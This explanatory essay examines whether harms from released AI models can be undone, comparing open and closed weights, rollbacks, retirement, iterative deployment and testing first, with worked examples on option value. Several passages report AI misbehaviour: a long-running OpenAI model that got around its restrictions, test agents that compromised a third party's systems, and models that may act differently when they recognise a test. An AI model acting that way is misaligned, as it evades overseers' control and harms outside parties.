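# Which harms from released AI models can be undone and which cannot

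## What counts as undoing a harm

Developers of AI models sometimes find out only after release that a model causes harm. For example, a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice, or a model may be more useful to hackers than its developer's tests had suggested. The developer can then change the model, restrict who uses it or withdraw it. These steps may prevent further harm, but they do not retrieve copies that people have already downloaded or cure anyone whom the advice made ill. People in AI governance disagree about how much weight a company should give these limits when deciding whether to release a model, partly because they use the word "fix" for quite different things.

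### Weights, and who holds them

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and the finished set is a file that can be copied like any other. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data.

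A closed model stays on servers run by its developer or a licensed host, such as a cloud company. Users send it text and get text back, but never hold the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. (Open-weight is a looser category than open-source. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models, but under a restrictive licence and without the training code.) Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. For undoing harm, the most important question is whether the weights have left the developer's control. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers can still shut the service off at any time, but once the weights are public, nobody can roll back every copy.

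Weights can also be stolen, even when the developer intends to keep them closed. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, but they warn that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers.

### Patches, rollbacks and retirements

A patch is any change that a developer makes after release to reduce a harm. The developer can retrain the model, which changes its weights. Other patches leave the weights unchanged, such as adding a filter that blocks certain requests or answers, or changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The host of a closed model can apply any of these patches for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

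A rollback puts an earlier version of the model back in service, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It removes the new fault, but it also removes the update's improvements and brings back any faults of the older version.

Retirement permanently ends access to a closed model. Many people call this deprecation, but Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page uses "deprecated" for a Claude model that still works but is due for retirement, and "retired" for one that no longer accepts requests. For instance, Anthropic notified developers on 30 September 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. These dates apply to the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and Google's own managed service set their own schedules, so a model retired on one platform can still be available on another. Anthropic usually retires old models to free capacity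 for new ones.

Retiring a model also doesn't mean deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can offer past models again. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A developer that keeps the weights can reverse a mistaken withdrawal, but if it withdrew the model for being dangerous, it still has the dangerous weights.

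Developers have less drastic options than retiring a model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, group the responses into five kinds: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down, which in the extreme case means destroying it. They expect some catastrophic risks to appear only after deployment, partly because testing is immature and partly because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. They concede that their restrictions largely can't be enforced for open-source models. Their framework, which borrows from incident response in cybersecurity, ends with a stage of recovery and follow-up. This stage mainly restores the service, as staff repair the model, reopen access and review what went wrong.

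### Three things a fix can mean

That is a sensible goal for an engineering team, but it is only one meaning of "fixed". Someone who says that a developer has fixed a harmful model may mean that the harm will not recur. They may also mean that the developer has recalled what the release gave people, so that those who obtained a dangerous ability or piece of information no longer have it. In the most demanding sense, they mean that somebody has restored the people or things harmed.

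Fixing a model does not always undo the harm it caused, as a hypothetical case shows. A pharmacy chain's chatbot runs on a closed model. After a faulty update, it starts to give the maximum daily amount of a common painkiller as a single dose. Over the next week, 2,000 people ask about the drug, 60 follow the advice, and three are hospitalized, one with permanent liver damage. On the eighth day a pharmacist reports the problem, and the developer rolls back the update within an hour.

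The rollback stops the error from recurring, so nobody who asks on the ninth day gets the wrong figure. But it doesn't remove the figure from a note in someone's kitchen cupboard or from a group chat where a parent pasted it, and it does nothing for the three patients. The chain can write to the 2,000 people, if it has their addresses, and some of them will throw the note away in time. It can also pay the hospital bills. These are separate acts, and their results are much less certain. Almost all of the damage happened before anyone knew there was something to repair. Detection took a week and the repair took an hour, so a developer who made the repair twice as fast would have spared almost nobody.

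If the chatbot had run on downloaded weights, preventing a repeat would also have been harder, because every business that had installed the faulty version would have had to replace it.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definitions of two terms that cover part of this. "Withdrawal" means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain off the market. "Recall" means getting a system back from deployers who already have it, or disabling it. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses a system for something other than personal, non-professional activity, so recall does not cover a hobbyist's copy at home. Both terms apply only to the system, so neither covers harm to a person, such as the patient in the pharmacy case.

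### Reversible, compensable and irreversible harm

A harm is reversible if someone can realistically restore the earlier state, and irreversible if nobody can. It is compensable if the earlier state will not return exactly, but the injured party accepts something else, usually a payment or a replacement, as equivalent. Many compensable harms are also irreversible, strictly speaking, but they have a separate name because the difference matters little to the injured party.

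Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, make similar distinctions more narrowly, for the actions that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) perform on files, databases and accounts. In their view, exact restoration requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the party who wants to undo the action already has the power to restore that state without help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

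The test applies fairly well to model releases. In the pharmacy case, the developer had saved the old version and controlled the servers, so it could restore the model exactly. The advice failed the test as soon as one customer read it. A developer that has published weights may have perfect records of the earlier model, but it can't change the copies on other people's computers. A damaged liver also fails the test, because there is no saved copy to restore.

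Waghmare and Sufi place a class called "hard to recover" between compensable and irreversible, for cases that need a human, an outside process or effort without a known limit. The boundaries are hard to apply. When Sufi rated 148 tools with the help of an AI system, only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were stricter. Ratings by one co-author with an AI assistant are a poor test of whether people in general would agree, but the mismatches are still instructive because several depended on who counts as an outside observer and who can carry out the recovery.

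Environmental lawyers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that reversibility is a continuum and that the useful question is how much a reversal would cost. Even a lost forest can sometimes come back. In another sense, Sunstein observes, every loss is irreversible because time runs one way. An afternoon spent playing tennis can't later be spent working. That sense doesn't distinguish some harms from others, so a usable definition needs a threshold. One option is to call a harm irreversible if it can't be undone at any realistic cost, though people will disagree about which costs are realistic.

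According to Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), people who call the extinction of a species irreversible partly mean that they do not value the species on the same scale as money, however large the sum. Sunstein therefore counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, and also when a remedy exists but is not enough. For example, a court can award damages to the parents of a dead child, but it would be odd to call the harm compensable for that reason.

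### Permanent is not the same as severe

Whether a harm can be undone is separate from how serious it is. If a chatbot shows one customer's home address to a few strangers, nobody can make them unsee it, but quite possibly nothing more will come of it. A faulty update that takes down the appointment system of every hospital in a region for two days is a far bigger event, yet its harm may be undone within a month if staff clear the whole backlog and nobody's condition worsened during the wait. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, whose loss is irreversible but doesn't justify special precautions.

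The AI Act separates seriousness from irreversibility in at least one place, its definition of a "serious incident", which includes a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on how providers of high-risk AI systems should report incidents, sets a separate test for each. Its examples of irreversibility include the loss of patient data or civil registries that nobody can reliably reconstruct, and damage to a power substation that would take years to replace. A substation is replaceable in principle, so here too irreversibility is a matter of time and cost. Harm to a person's health only has to be serious, and under the draft a temporary impairment or a hospital stay qualifies. The reporting deadlines do not correspond to permanence either, since a provider has two days to report an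 irreversible infrastructure failure and ten to report a death.

Another provision of the Act merges the two ideas, apparently on purpose. When the Commission considers extending the list of high-risk uses, it must weigh how easily someone could correct or reverse a system's outcomes. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. This is defensible as a rule of caution, but it is inaccurate as a description because some health harms, such as a rash that clears up in three days, are easily reversible.

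*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) also treats irreversible harms as ethically more severe, because they cannot be repaired or compensated. That seems right for harms of equal size. If two people have the same burn, the one whose scar never fades is worse off. But it doesn't help to rank a minor permanent harm against a temporary disaster. Sunstein's comparison of irreversibility to an amplifier handles both cases better, because it implies that permanence adds little to a minor harm.

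Whether a harm is permanent matters apart from its size, because permanence limits which remedies can work. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models the expected harm from a single AI agent as EH = PHA × SGH × BR, where PHA is the probability that the agent takes a harmful action, SGH is the severity of the resulting harm, and BR is the "blast radius", or how widely the harm is felt. The model divides harm into reversible and irreversible parts and includes three ways to contain it: reviewing actions to catch harmful ones, undoing them, and preventing them by removing the agent's opportunity to do harm. In the model, neither review nor undoing can replace prevention for the irreversible part. This is true of undoing almost by definition, but for review it depends on what the reviewer does, since requiring approval before each action is already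 close to prevention.

### Who could still act

Someone else may be able to undo a harm that the developer cannot. The table lists eight situations that can follow a release and who might be able to act in each.

| What has happened | What undoing it would take | Who could still act? |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model behaves harmfully | Every user loses access to the faulty version | The developer? A licensed host? |
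| Dangerous weights are public | Every copy disappears or stops working | A hosting platform? The state? Nobody? |
| A rival has trained a model on another model's outputs (distillation) | The copy loses the abilities it gained | The original developer? The state? Nobody? |
| A model has disclosed hazardous information | Readers lose the information, or can no longer use it | The state? Nobody? |
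| A chatbot's advice has injured someone | The person recovers | The victim? The developer? A court? Nobody? |
| Harmful AI-made content has spread | Every copy comes down, and its effects on viewers and victims end | A platform? The victim? The state? |
| An AI agent has deleted, paid or published something | The earlier state returns and later work survives | The victim? The platform? The developer? |
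| Competitors have matched a risky capability | All of them give it up | The developers together? The state? Nobody? |

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what they imply for releases. Advocates of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and learning from each step before the next, argue that many faults show up only in use, so it is safer to release early and correct them quickly. Others argue that if a capability could not be recalled after release, the developer should test it first and withhold it if the tests go badly. A third group expects dangerous capabilities to spread whatever any one developer does, and would focus on defences that help society withstand the harm and recover from it.

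## The case for releasing early and correcting later

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the best-known advocate of iterative deployment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, traces the idea to the company's 2019 release of the language model GPT-2.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company released only a much smaller version, without the training code or dataset. It called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, so it mainly hoped to gain time for discussion.

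In May OpenAI called the plan staged release and defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". After each stage, people would have time to assess the models and measure their effects. OpenAI published the next size up and shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security. It released the full version in November, nine months after the February announcement.

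By then, Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, had surveyed people on how credible they found GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version and 6.07 for the medium one, so OpenAI judged that releasing the full model would add little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

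OpenAI published weights at every stage, so each release was irreversible, but staging let the company look for problems with a weaker model before releasing a stronger one. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating.

### From staged release to iterative deployment

OpenAI later turned this experience into a general policy. Its early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two ways AI might progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person). If AGI arrives in a single jump, developers can only practise for that moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now sees its handling of GPT-2 as an example of this approach. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from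 each system how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". An earlier OpenAI essay on planning for AGI similarly argued for deploying less powerful versions first, to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that the fear about GPT-2 was, in retrospect, "a misplaced worry", but that it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he calls "one of the most important things we've figured out".

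Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later headed policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting this history (Fortune, 2025). He argued that the 2025 post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. They disagree about the burden of proof. In 2019 OpenAI held back each larger model until it had some evidence about the smaller ones. A developer could also release models in steps but publish each new one unless somebody proves it dangerous. The two policies differ most when evidence is scarce, as it often is just before a release.

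Other developers have endorsed parts of the approach. In 2022 Cohere and AI21 Labs joined OpenAI in a statement of best practices that urged companies to publish what they learn about safety and misuse. That supports learning from deployment but doesn't establish how early to deploy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which describes staged release as a general method, finds no standard interval between stages and notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

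### The premises and their evidence

Put together, the argument for releasing early and correcting later (the patch-later approach) has five premises:

1. Laboratory tests miss faults that real use reveals.
2. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, each failure stays small.
3. Developers notice failures quickly.
4. Developers can correct the failures they notice.
5. Society adapts better to gradual change than to a sudden jump.

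Much of the dispute is about whether these assumptions are true. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's 2025 post a strong document given its assumptions, but strongly disagrees with several of them.

There is good evidence that tests miss faults. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that actual misuse of the company's models often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI's tests also failed to stop the release of an excessively flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model, built to work alone for long periods, that got around its restrictions in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". However, it discovered the model's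 behavior during limited, monitored use inside the company. The case is a reason to watch people use a model before trusting it, which a developer can do without releasing the model to the public.

Small steps are harder to guarantee. The last stage of GPT-2's release was a small step, since doubling the number of parameters barely changed how credible people found the text. But developers can't choose how much ability a larger model will gain. OpenAI reported that Astra, a model it was preparing for release in September 2026, was significantly better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that with suitable tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief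 scientist, Pachocki, expects that on the current path the next few years will bring jumps at least as large as the recent ones. Even a small gain can matter a great deal if it lets a model finish an attack it previously almost finished.

How quickly developers notice a failure depends on where the model runs and what kind of harm it does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring picks up worrying behaviour by a model in training or testing. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, and it works only on machines that OpenAI controls. For GPT-2, whose weights were public, the company built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too inaccurate to rely on alone. Developers may never learn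 of some harms. For example, someone who takes a wrong dose at home on a chatbot's advice may not realize that the advice was to blame.

There is fair evidence that developers can correct faults in models they still control. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI paused access, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. Corrections can also carry over to the next model. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

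But a developer can lose control sooner than it plans to. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked after 12 days.

Advocates rely largely on analogy to argue that society adapts better to gradual change. OpenAI points out that cars became broadly beneficial only because societies built systems around them, such as seat belts. The comparison is apt, but it also shows how slow adaptation can be. People drove for decades before seat belts became standard, and many died in crashes they would have survived with one. GPT-2 provides some direct evidence, since outside researchers used the nine months to study misuse and detection, but it was a fairly weak model. In later recommendations on AI progress, OpenAI considers a future to which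 society could not easily adapt in the "normal way", and doubts that typical regulation would help much either.

### Conceding that some harms are permanent

Only the premise about correction concerns reversibility, and correction is only expected to keep a harm from recurring. Small steps limit damage but do not undo it. The premises about tests and gradual change concern learning, while noticing failures quickly helps with both learning and correction. A defender of early release can therefore accept that some harms are permanent and still argue that early release prevents larger ones.

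Suppose a rare fault permanently injures 10 of every million people who use a model. If the developer releases an early version to a million people, it should expect 10 injuries. If it waits, and the fault first appears in a later model with 100 million users, it should expect 1,000. Let *p* be the probability that the early release leads the developer to find and fix the fault before the larger release. The expected number of injuries is 10 + 1,000(1 − *p*) with the early release and 1,000 without it. Early release therefore leads to fewer expected injuries whenever *p* is above 1%, even though the injuries cannot be undone.

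A trial with 10,000 volunteers would probably not reveal the fault, because the chance of even one such injury among them is only about 10%. Perhaps the best argument for wide release is that some faults are so rare that a developer is unlikely to see them until a great many people use the model.

The calculation assumes that the early failure is much smaller than the later one. If the early model could help someone start an epidemic, its failure could injure far more than 10 people. The calculation also assumes that the developer has no safer way to find the fault. If a laboratory test would reveal it, testing first would avoid the 10 injuries as well as the 1,000.

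### Tests that users did not agree to

The main objection is that, even if early release reduces the total, the 10 injured people never agreed to be the ones the developer learned from. Researchers who run a drug trial must normally tell participants about the risks, monitor their health and let them leave. The customers of the pharmacy chatbot in the earlier example did not know they were helping to find a fault. A line in the terms of service about possible errors is a poor substitute for informed consent. People who never use the model, such as the target of a scam written with it, cannot refuse. Most of the benefit goes to later users and to the developer, which earns money from the release.

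Starting with volunteers would partly answer this objection. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers. But volunteers can consent only to risks to themselves, and a model can harm outsiders even before its release. In a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests compromised a third party's systems.

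Defenders of early release reply that delay also harms people who did not consent to it. If a model would help doctors catch a disease earlier, some patients may die during an extra year of testing, and those deaths cannot be undone either. Limiting access can also harm security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix vulnerabilities, at a time when AI-assisted attacks are growing. Pachocki considers the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". A developer that withholds a model also learns little about how it fails in ordinary use.

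This reply is convincing when a release would give people something important that they can't get elsewhere. It is much weaker for a routine chatbot update, where waiting another month only means that users keep the previous version a little longer. The point about security also supports giving defenders early access, which a developer can do before a general release.

### How OpenAI qualified the view in 2026

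Before 2026, OpenAI had attached conditions to iterative deployment. In its essay on planning for AGI, it promised to "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefits and risks shifted. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, also bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

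In April 2026 Altman reaffirmed iterative deployment but added, "We do not mean this as our only safety strategy". He also wrote that minimizing harm would mean "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing constraints as evidence came in. Some of the pressure to slow down came from outside OpenAI. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, that the Trump administration had asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer.

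In August, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. It said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training" ("aligned" means behaving as intended and remaining responsive to human oversight). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, the company wrote that this stage of AI development required "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". A few days later, Pachocki said that scaling AI systems "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety".

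At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Beaumont (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026), the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont describes the delay as part of a broader industry push to slow development until safety measures catch up.

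OpenAI still uses iterative deployment, and wrote that the failures of its long-running model "reinforced the value" of the approach. But with its most capable models, it now relies more on employees and small groups of testers to find faults before the public gets access. This moves its practice back towards the staged release of GPT-2, except that Astra is a closed model.

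## The case for testing first what cannot be recalled

OpenAI has also been more careful when it would not be able to withdraw a model. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Altman wrote in a post that Gizmodo (2025) reproduced. His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder: *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss-120b, that August. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have since downloaded it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

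The delay reflects a general view that a developer needs stronger evidence of safety before an irreversible step, such as publishing weights, than before one it can correct later. Economists worked out much of this reasoning in the 1970s while studying forests.

### The value of keeping an option open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies developments that permanently change a natural area. In the paper's example, which Sunstein retells, the authorities can keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. They don't yet know how much the forest will be worth to future visitors. They can preserve it now and still log it in ten years, but they can't bring it back once it is logged. Preservation therefore has a benefit beyond recreation, because it lets the authorities act on what they learn in the meantime.

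Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

Economists call the extra benefit quasi-option value, and *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) shows how to calculate it. Suppose the authorities preserve the forest for now. Let V̂ be the expected value of preserving it if they make the later decision with new information, and V* the expected value if they make it with only today's knowledge. The quasi-option value is V̂ − V*. It is never negative, because the authorities can ignore information that turns out to be useless.

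The argument for testing first depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and, as the OECD stresses, a real chance to learn more. Even then, waiting may be the wrong choice. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's own warning that an action's being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". The benefits of acting may outweigh the loss of the option to decide later.

### Who applies this to AI

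The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, made one of the clearest statements of this view. In a submission to the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which was collecting comments on open model weights in March 2024, MIRI (2024) argued that a developer should release weights only if "one can be confident that this will not cause significant harm". It called publication irreversible because anyone can then use the weights, "no matter how malicious or incautious".

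MIRI wanted to set a precedent for more capable models. It did not think the models of 2024 were likely to cause a catastrophe, and it even saw a case for making them more open. It also objected on moral grounds to developers imposing extreme risks on a public that had not consented to them, and that objection would hold even if the economic analysis supported the opposite conclusion.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of a model that could help amateurs create weapons of mass destruction, and recommends independent evaluation of any model that might have this ability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates its safety.

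MIRI has since called for caution at a much earlier stage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from its technical governance team, would halt dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using current AI applications. The team fears that building a superintelligence would be irreversible, whether or not anyone released it.

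### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a finished model and is considering the next two years. A safe model produces benefits worth 10 in each year after its release. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case it produces no benefit in the second year and does damage worth 120 if it is still in circulation.

Suppose first that the developer can recall the model. Releasing it now yields 10 in the first period and a 90% chance of another 10 in the second, for an expected value of 10 + 9 = 19. If the model proves dangerous, the developer withdraws it before the damage occurs. Waiting a year to run tests would lose the first 10 and leave an expected value of 9.

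If the developer can't recall the model, it must also count a 10% chance of losing 120. Releasing now is then worth 10 + 9 − 12 = 7. Waiting is now the better choice because it is still worth 9. A developer whose tests reveal the danger never releases the model, so it avoids that loss.

Next, suppose that tests reveal nothing and the danger shows up only after release. A developer that waits a year then learns nothing. Releasing in the second period would be worth 9 − 12 = −3, so the developer would never release, and waiting is worth 0. Releasing now is worth 7, so it is again the better choice.

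| Can the developer recall the model? | What reveals the danger? | Release now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Tests or release | 19 | 9 if tests work | Release now |
| No | Tests | 7 | 9 | Wait |
| No | Only release | 7 | 0 | Release now |

In the second row, waiting is worth 9 with tests and 0 without them, so the quasi-option value is 9. A developer that overlooked the chance to learn from tests would compare 7 for publishing with 0 for waiting and publish, which is the mistake Henry described.

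In the second row too, the better choice depends on more than whether the damage can be undone. Waiting is better there because the expected damage of 12 is larger than the 10 that the developer gives up in the first year. If a dangerous model did damage worth 90 instead of 120, the expected damage would be 9, and publishing now would be worth 10, compared with 9 for waiting.

Real tests catch only some dangerous models. Let *d* be the share they catch, and assume that they never raise a false alarm. If the developer publishes whenever the tests find nothing, waiting is worth 9 − 12(1 − *d*), or 12*d* − 3. That exceeds 7 only if *d* is above five sixths. On these numbers, a developer should wait for a test that catches 90% of dangerous models but not for one that catches 70%.

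### Where the knowledge comes from

People who favour testing first and people who favour releasing early could therefore agree on the size and probability of every harm and still disagree about what to do, because they differ on whether people discover dangers in a laboratory or through use.

Economists who model AI adoption are divided on the same question. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about a possible disaster simply as time passes, however many industries use the technology, and that some industries can't switch back if disaster strikes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as years go by without a disaster. If the potential damage is large, adoption should generally be slower for a technology that improves faster, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

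Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also considers the opposite assumption, that wider use of AI makes harm more likely to be discovered. Under that assumption, the prospect of learning is a reason to adopt faster if adoption is reversible. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere should hold back a little, while a mildly pessimistic one who would otherwise have avoided it has a reason to try some to learn whether it is harmful.

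Which assumption is right depends on the danger. Fisher and Hanemann point out that an oil company may have to drill to learn whether there is oil under the seabed. But biologists can learn whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without cutting it down. Many of the dangers that worry people about open weights can likewise be studied before release. MIRI suggests that a skilled evaluator test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon by trying to get that help, using every available technique for improving the model's performance. OpenAI ran tests of this general kind on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks, which OpenAI could learn without publishing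 the model.

Laboratory tests may miss other dangers. Gans notes that they can find an AI system's direct effects but may miss what happens once people change their behaviour in response. For example, a trial of a homework assistant might show that pupils write better essays without showing that they stop studying once everyone in the class has one.

Even for dangerous abilities, tests before release are incomplete. Users of an open-weight model can fine-tune it, merge it with others or strip out its safeguards, so the developer has to consider the many models that could be made from it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), ordinary tests of a model's answers show only the least that a determined person could do with it. The framework therefore considers it necessary for the developer to deliberately fine-tune the model for harm and test the result before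 release. But someone may still invent a better technique than the developer tried a year later, when the weights are already public.

This is a problem for MIRI, which asks developers to be confident before they publish but also says that nobody can currently establish the true limits of a model's capabilities, and that some models may behave differently when they recognize a test. For a very capable model, the standard then amounts to never publishing. That may be right, but the argument for it has to rest on the size of the possible loss, because a developer that can't learn from tests gains little by keeping the option to publish later. If the damage in the example were 1,200 instead of 120, publishing would be worth 10 + 9 − 120 = −101, and the developer should withhold the model even if it would never learn anything more.

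The case for publishing in order to learn is weak too. In the last row of the table, releasing is the best choice because of the benefits in the first year. What the developer learns adds nothing to the 7, because it can no longer act on it, although it may do better with its next model. A developer that needs to see a model in use can host it first and publish the weights later. Suppose that hosting is worth only 6 in the first year, because some users need the weights themselves, but reveals the danger just as well. Hosting first and then publishing if the model is safe is worth 6 + 9 = 15, more than any other choice open to a developer that can't recall published weights. Hosted use won't show everything that people could do with the weights, so the developer would still have to run the harmful fine-tuning tests itself.

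### Waiting has irreversible costs too

Defenders of early release point out that patients may die while a developer tests a model that could have helped them. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) turns this kind of point into a general objection to a strong version of the precautionary principle, which demands regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Long trials protect patients from badly tested drugs but keep good drugs from other patients. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Since every option carries risks, Sunstein argues, the principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

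Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies a similar argument to the most extreme case. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If success raised people's average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching immediately would increase the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%. When he allows for safety improving with time, the best delay is often a few years or less, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

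The 97% figure depends heavily on Bostrom's deliberate choice to leave out future generations. Counting them would make extinction a far greater loss. In a reply, the Swedish mathematician Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's own advice is also closer to testing first than readers might expect from the 97% figure. In many of his scenarios, developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

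Defenders of testing first can accept that people die because of the wait, since their calculation already counts that loss. In the worked example, it is the 10 that the developer gives up in the first year. If an early release would save enough additional lives to make the first year worth 13, publishing now would be worth 13 + 9 − 12 = 10, which is more than waiting would be worth. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats only a rule that counts the risks of acting and ignores the risks of waiting.

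Sunstein (2006) accepts a narrower rule in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, arguing that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something to keep the option of preventing it later. The amount depends on the case, and he warns elsewhere that the precaution may itself have irreversible effects.

Withholding a model's weights often does less harm than critics imply, because the developer can still offer the model as a hosted service. A hospital, for example, can use a hosted model to read scans. People lose only the uses that require the weights, such as running the model offline or studying its inner workings. MIRI concedes that the loss to outside safety researchers is serious, and suggests that the government fund limited access for them. The argument for withholding weights is weaker where people have no reliable internet connection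 or can't afford the hosted service.

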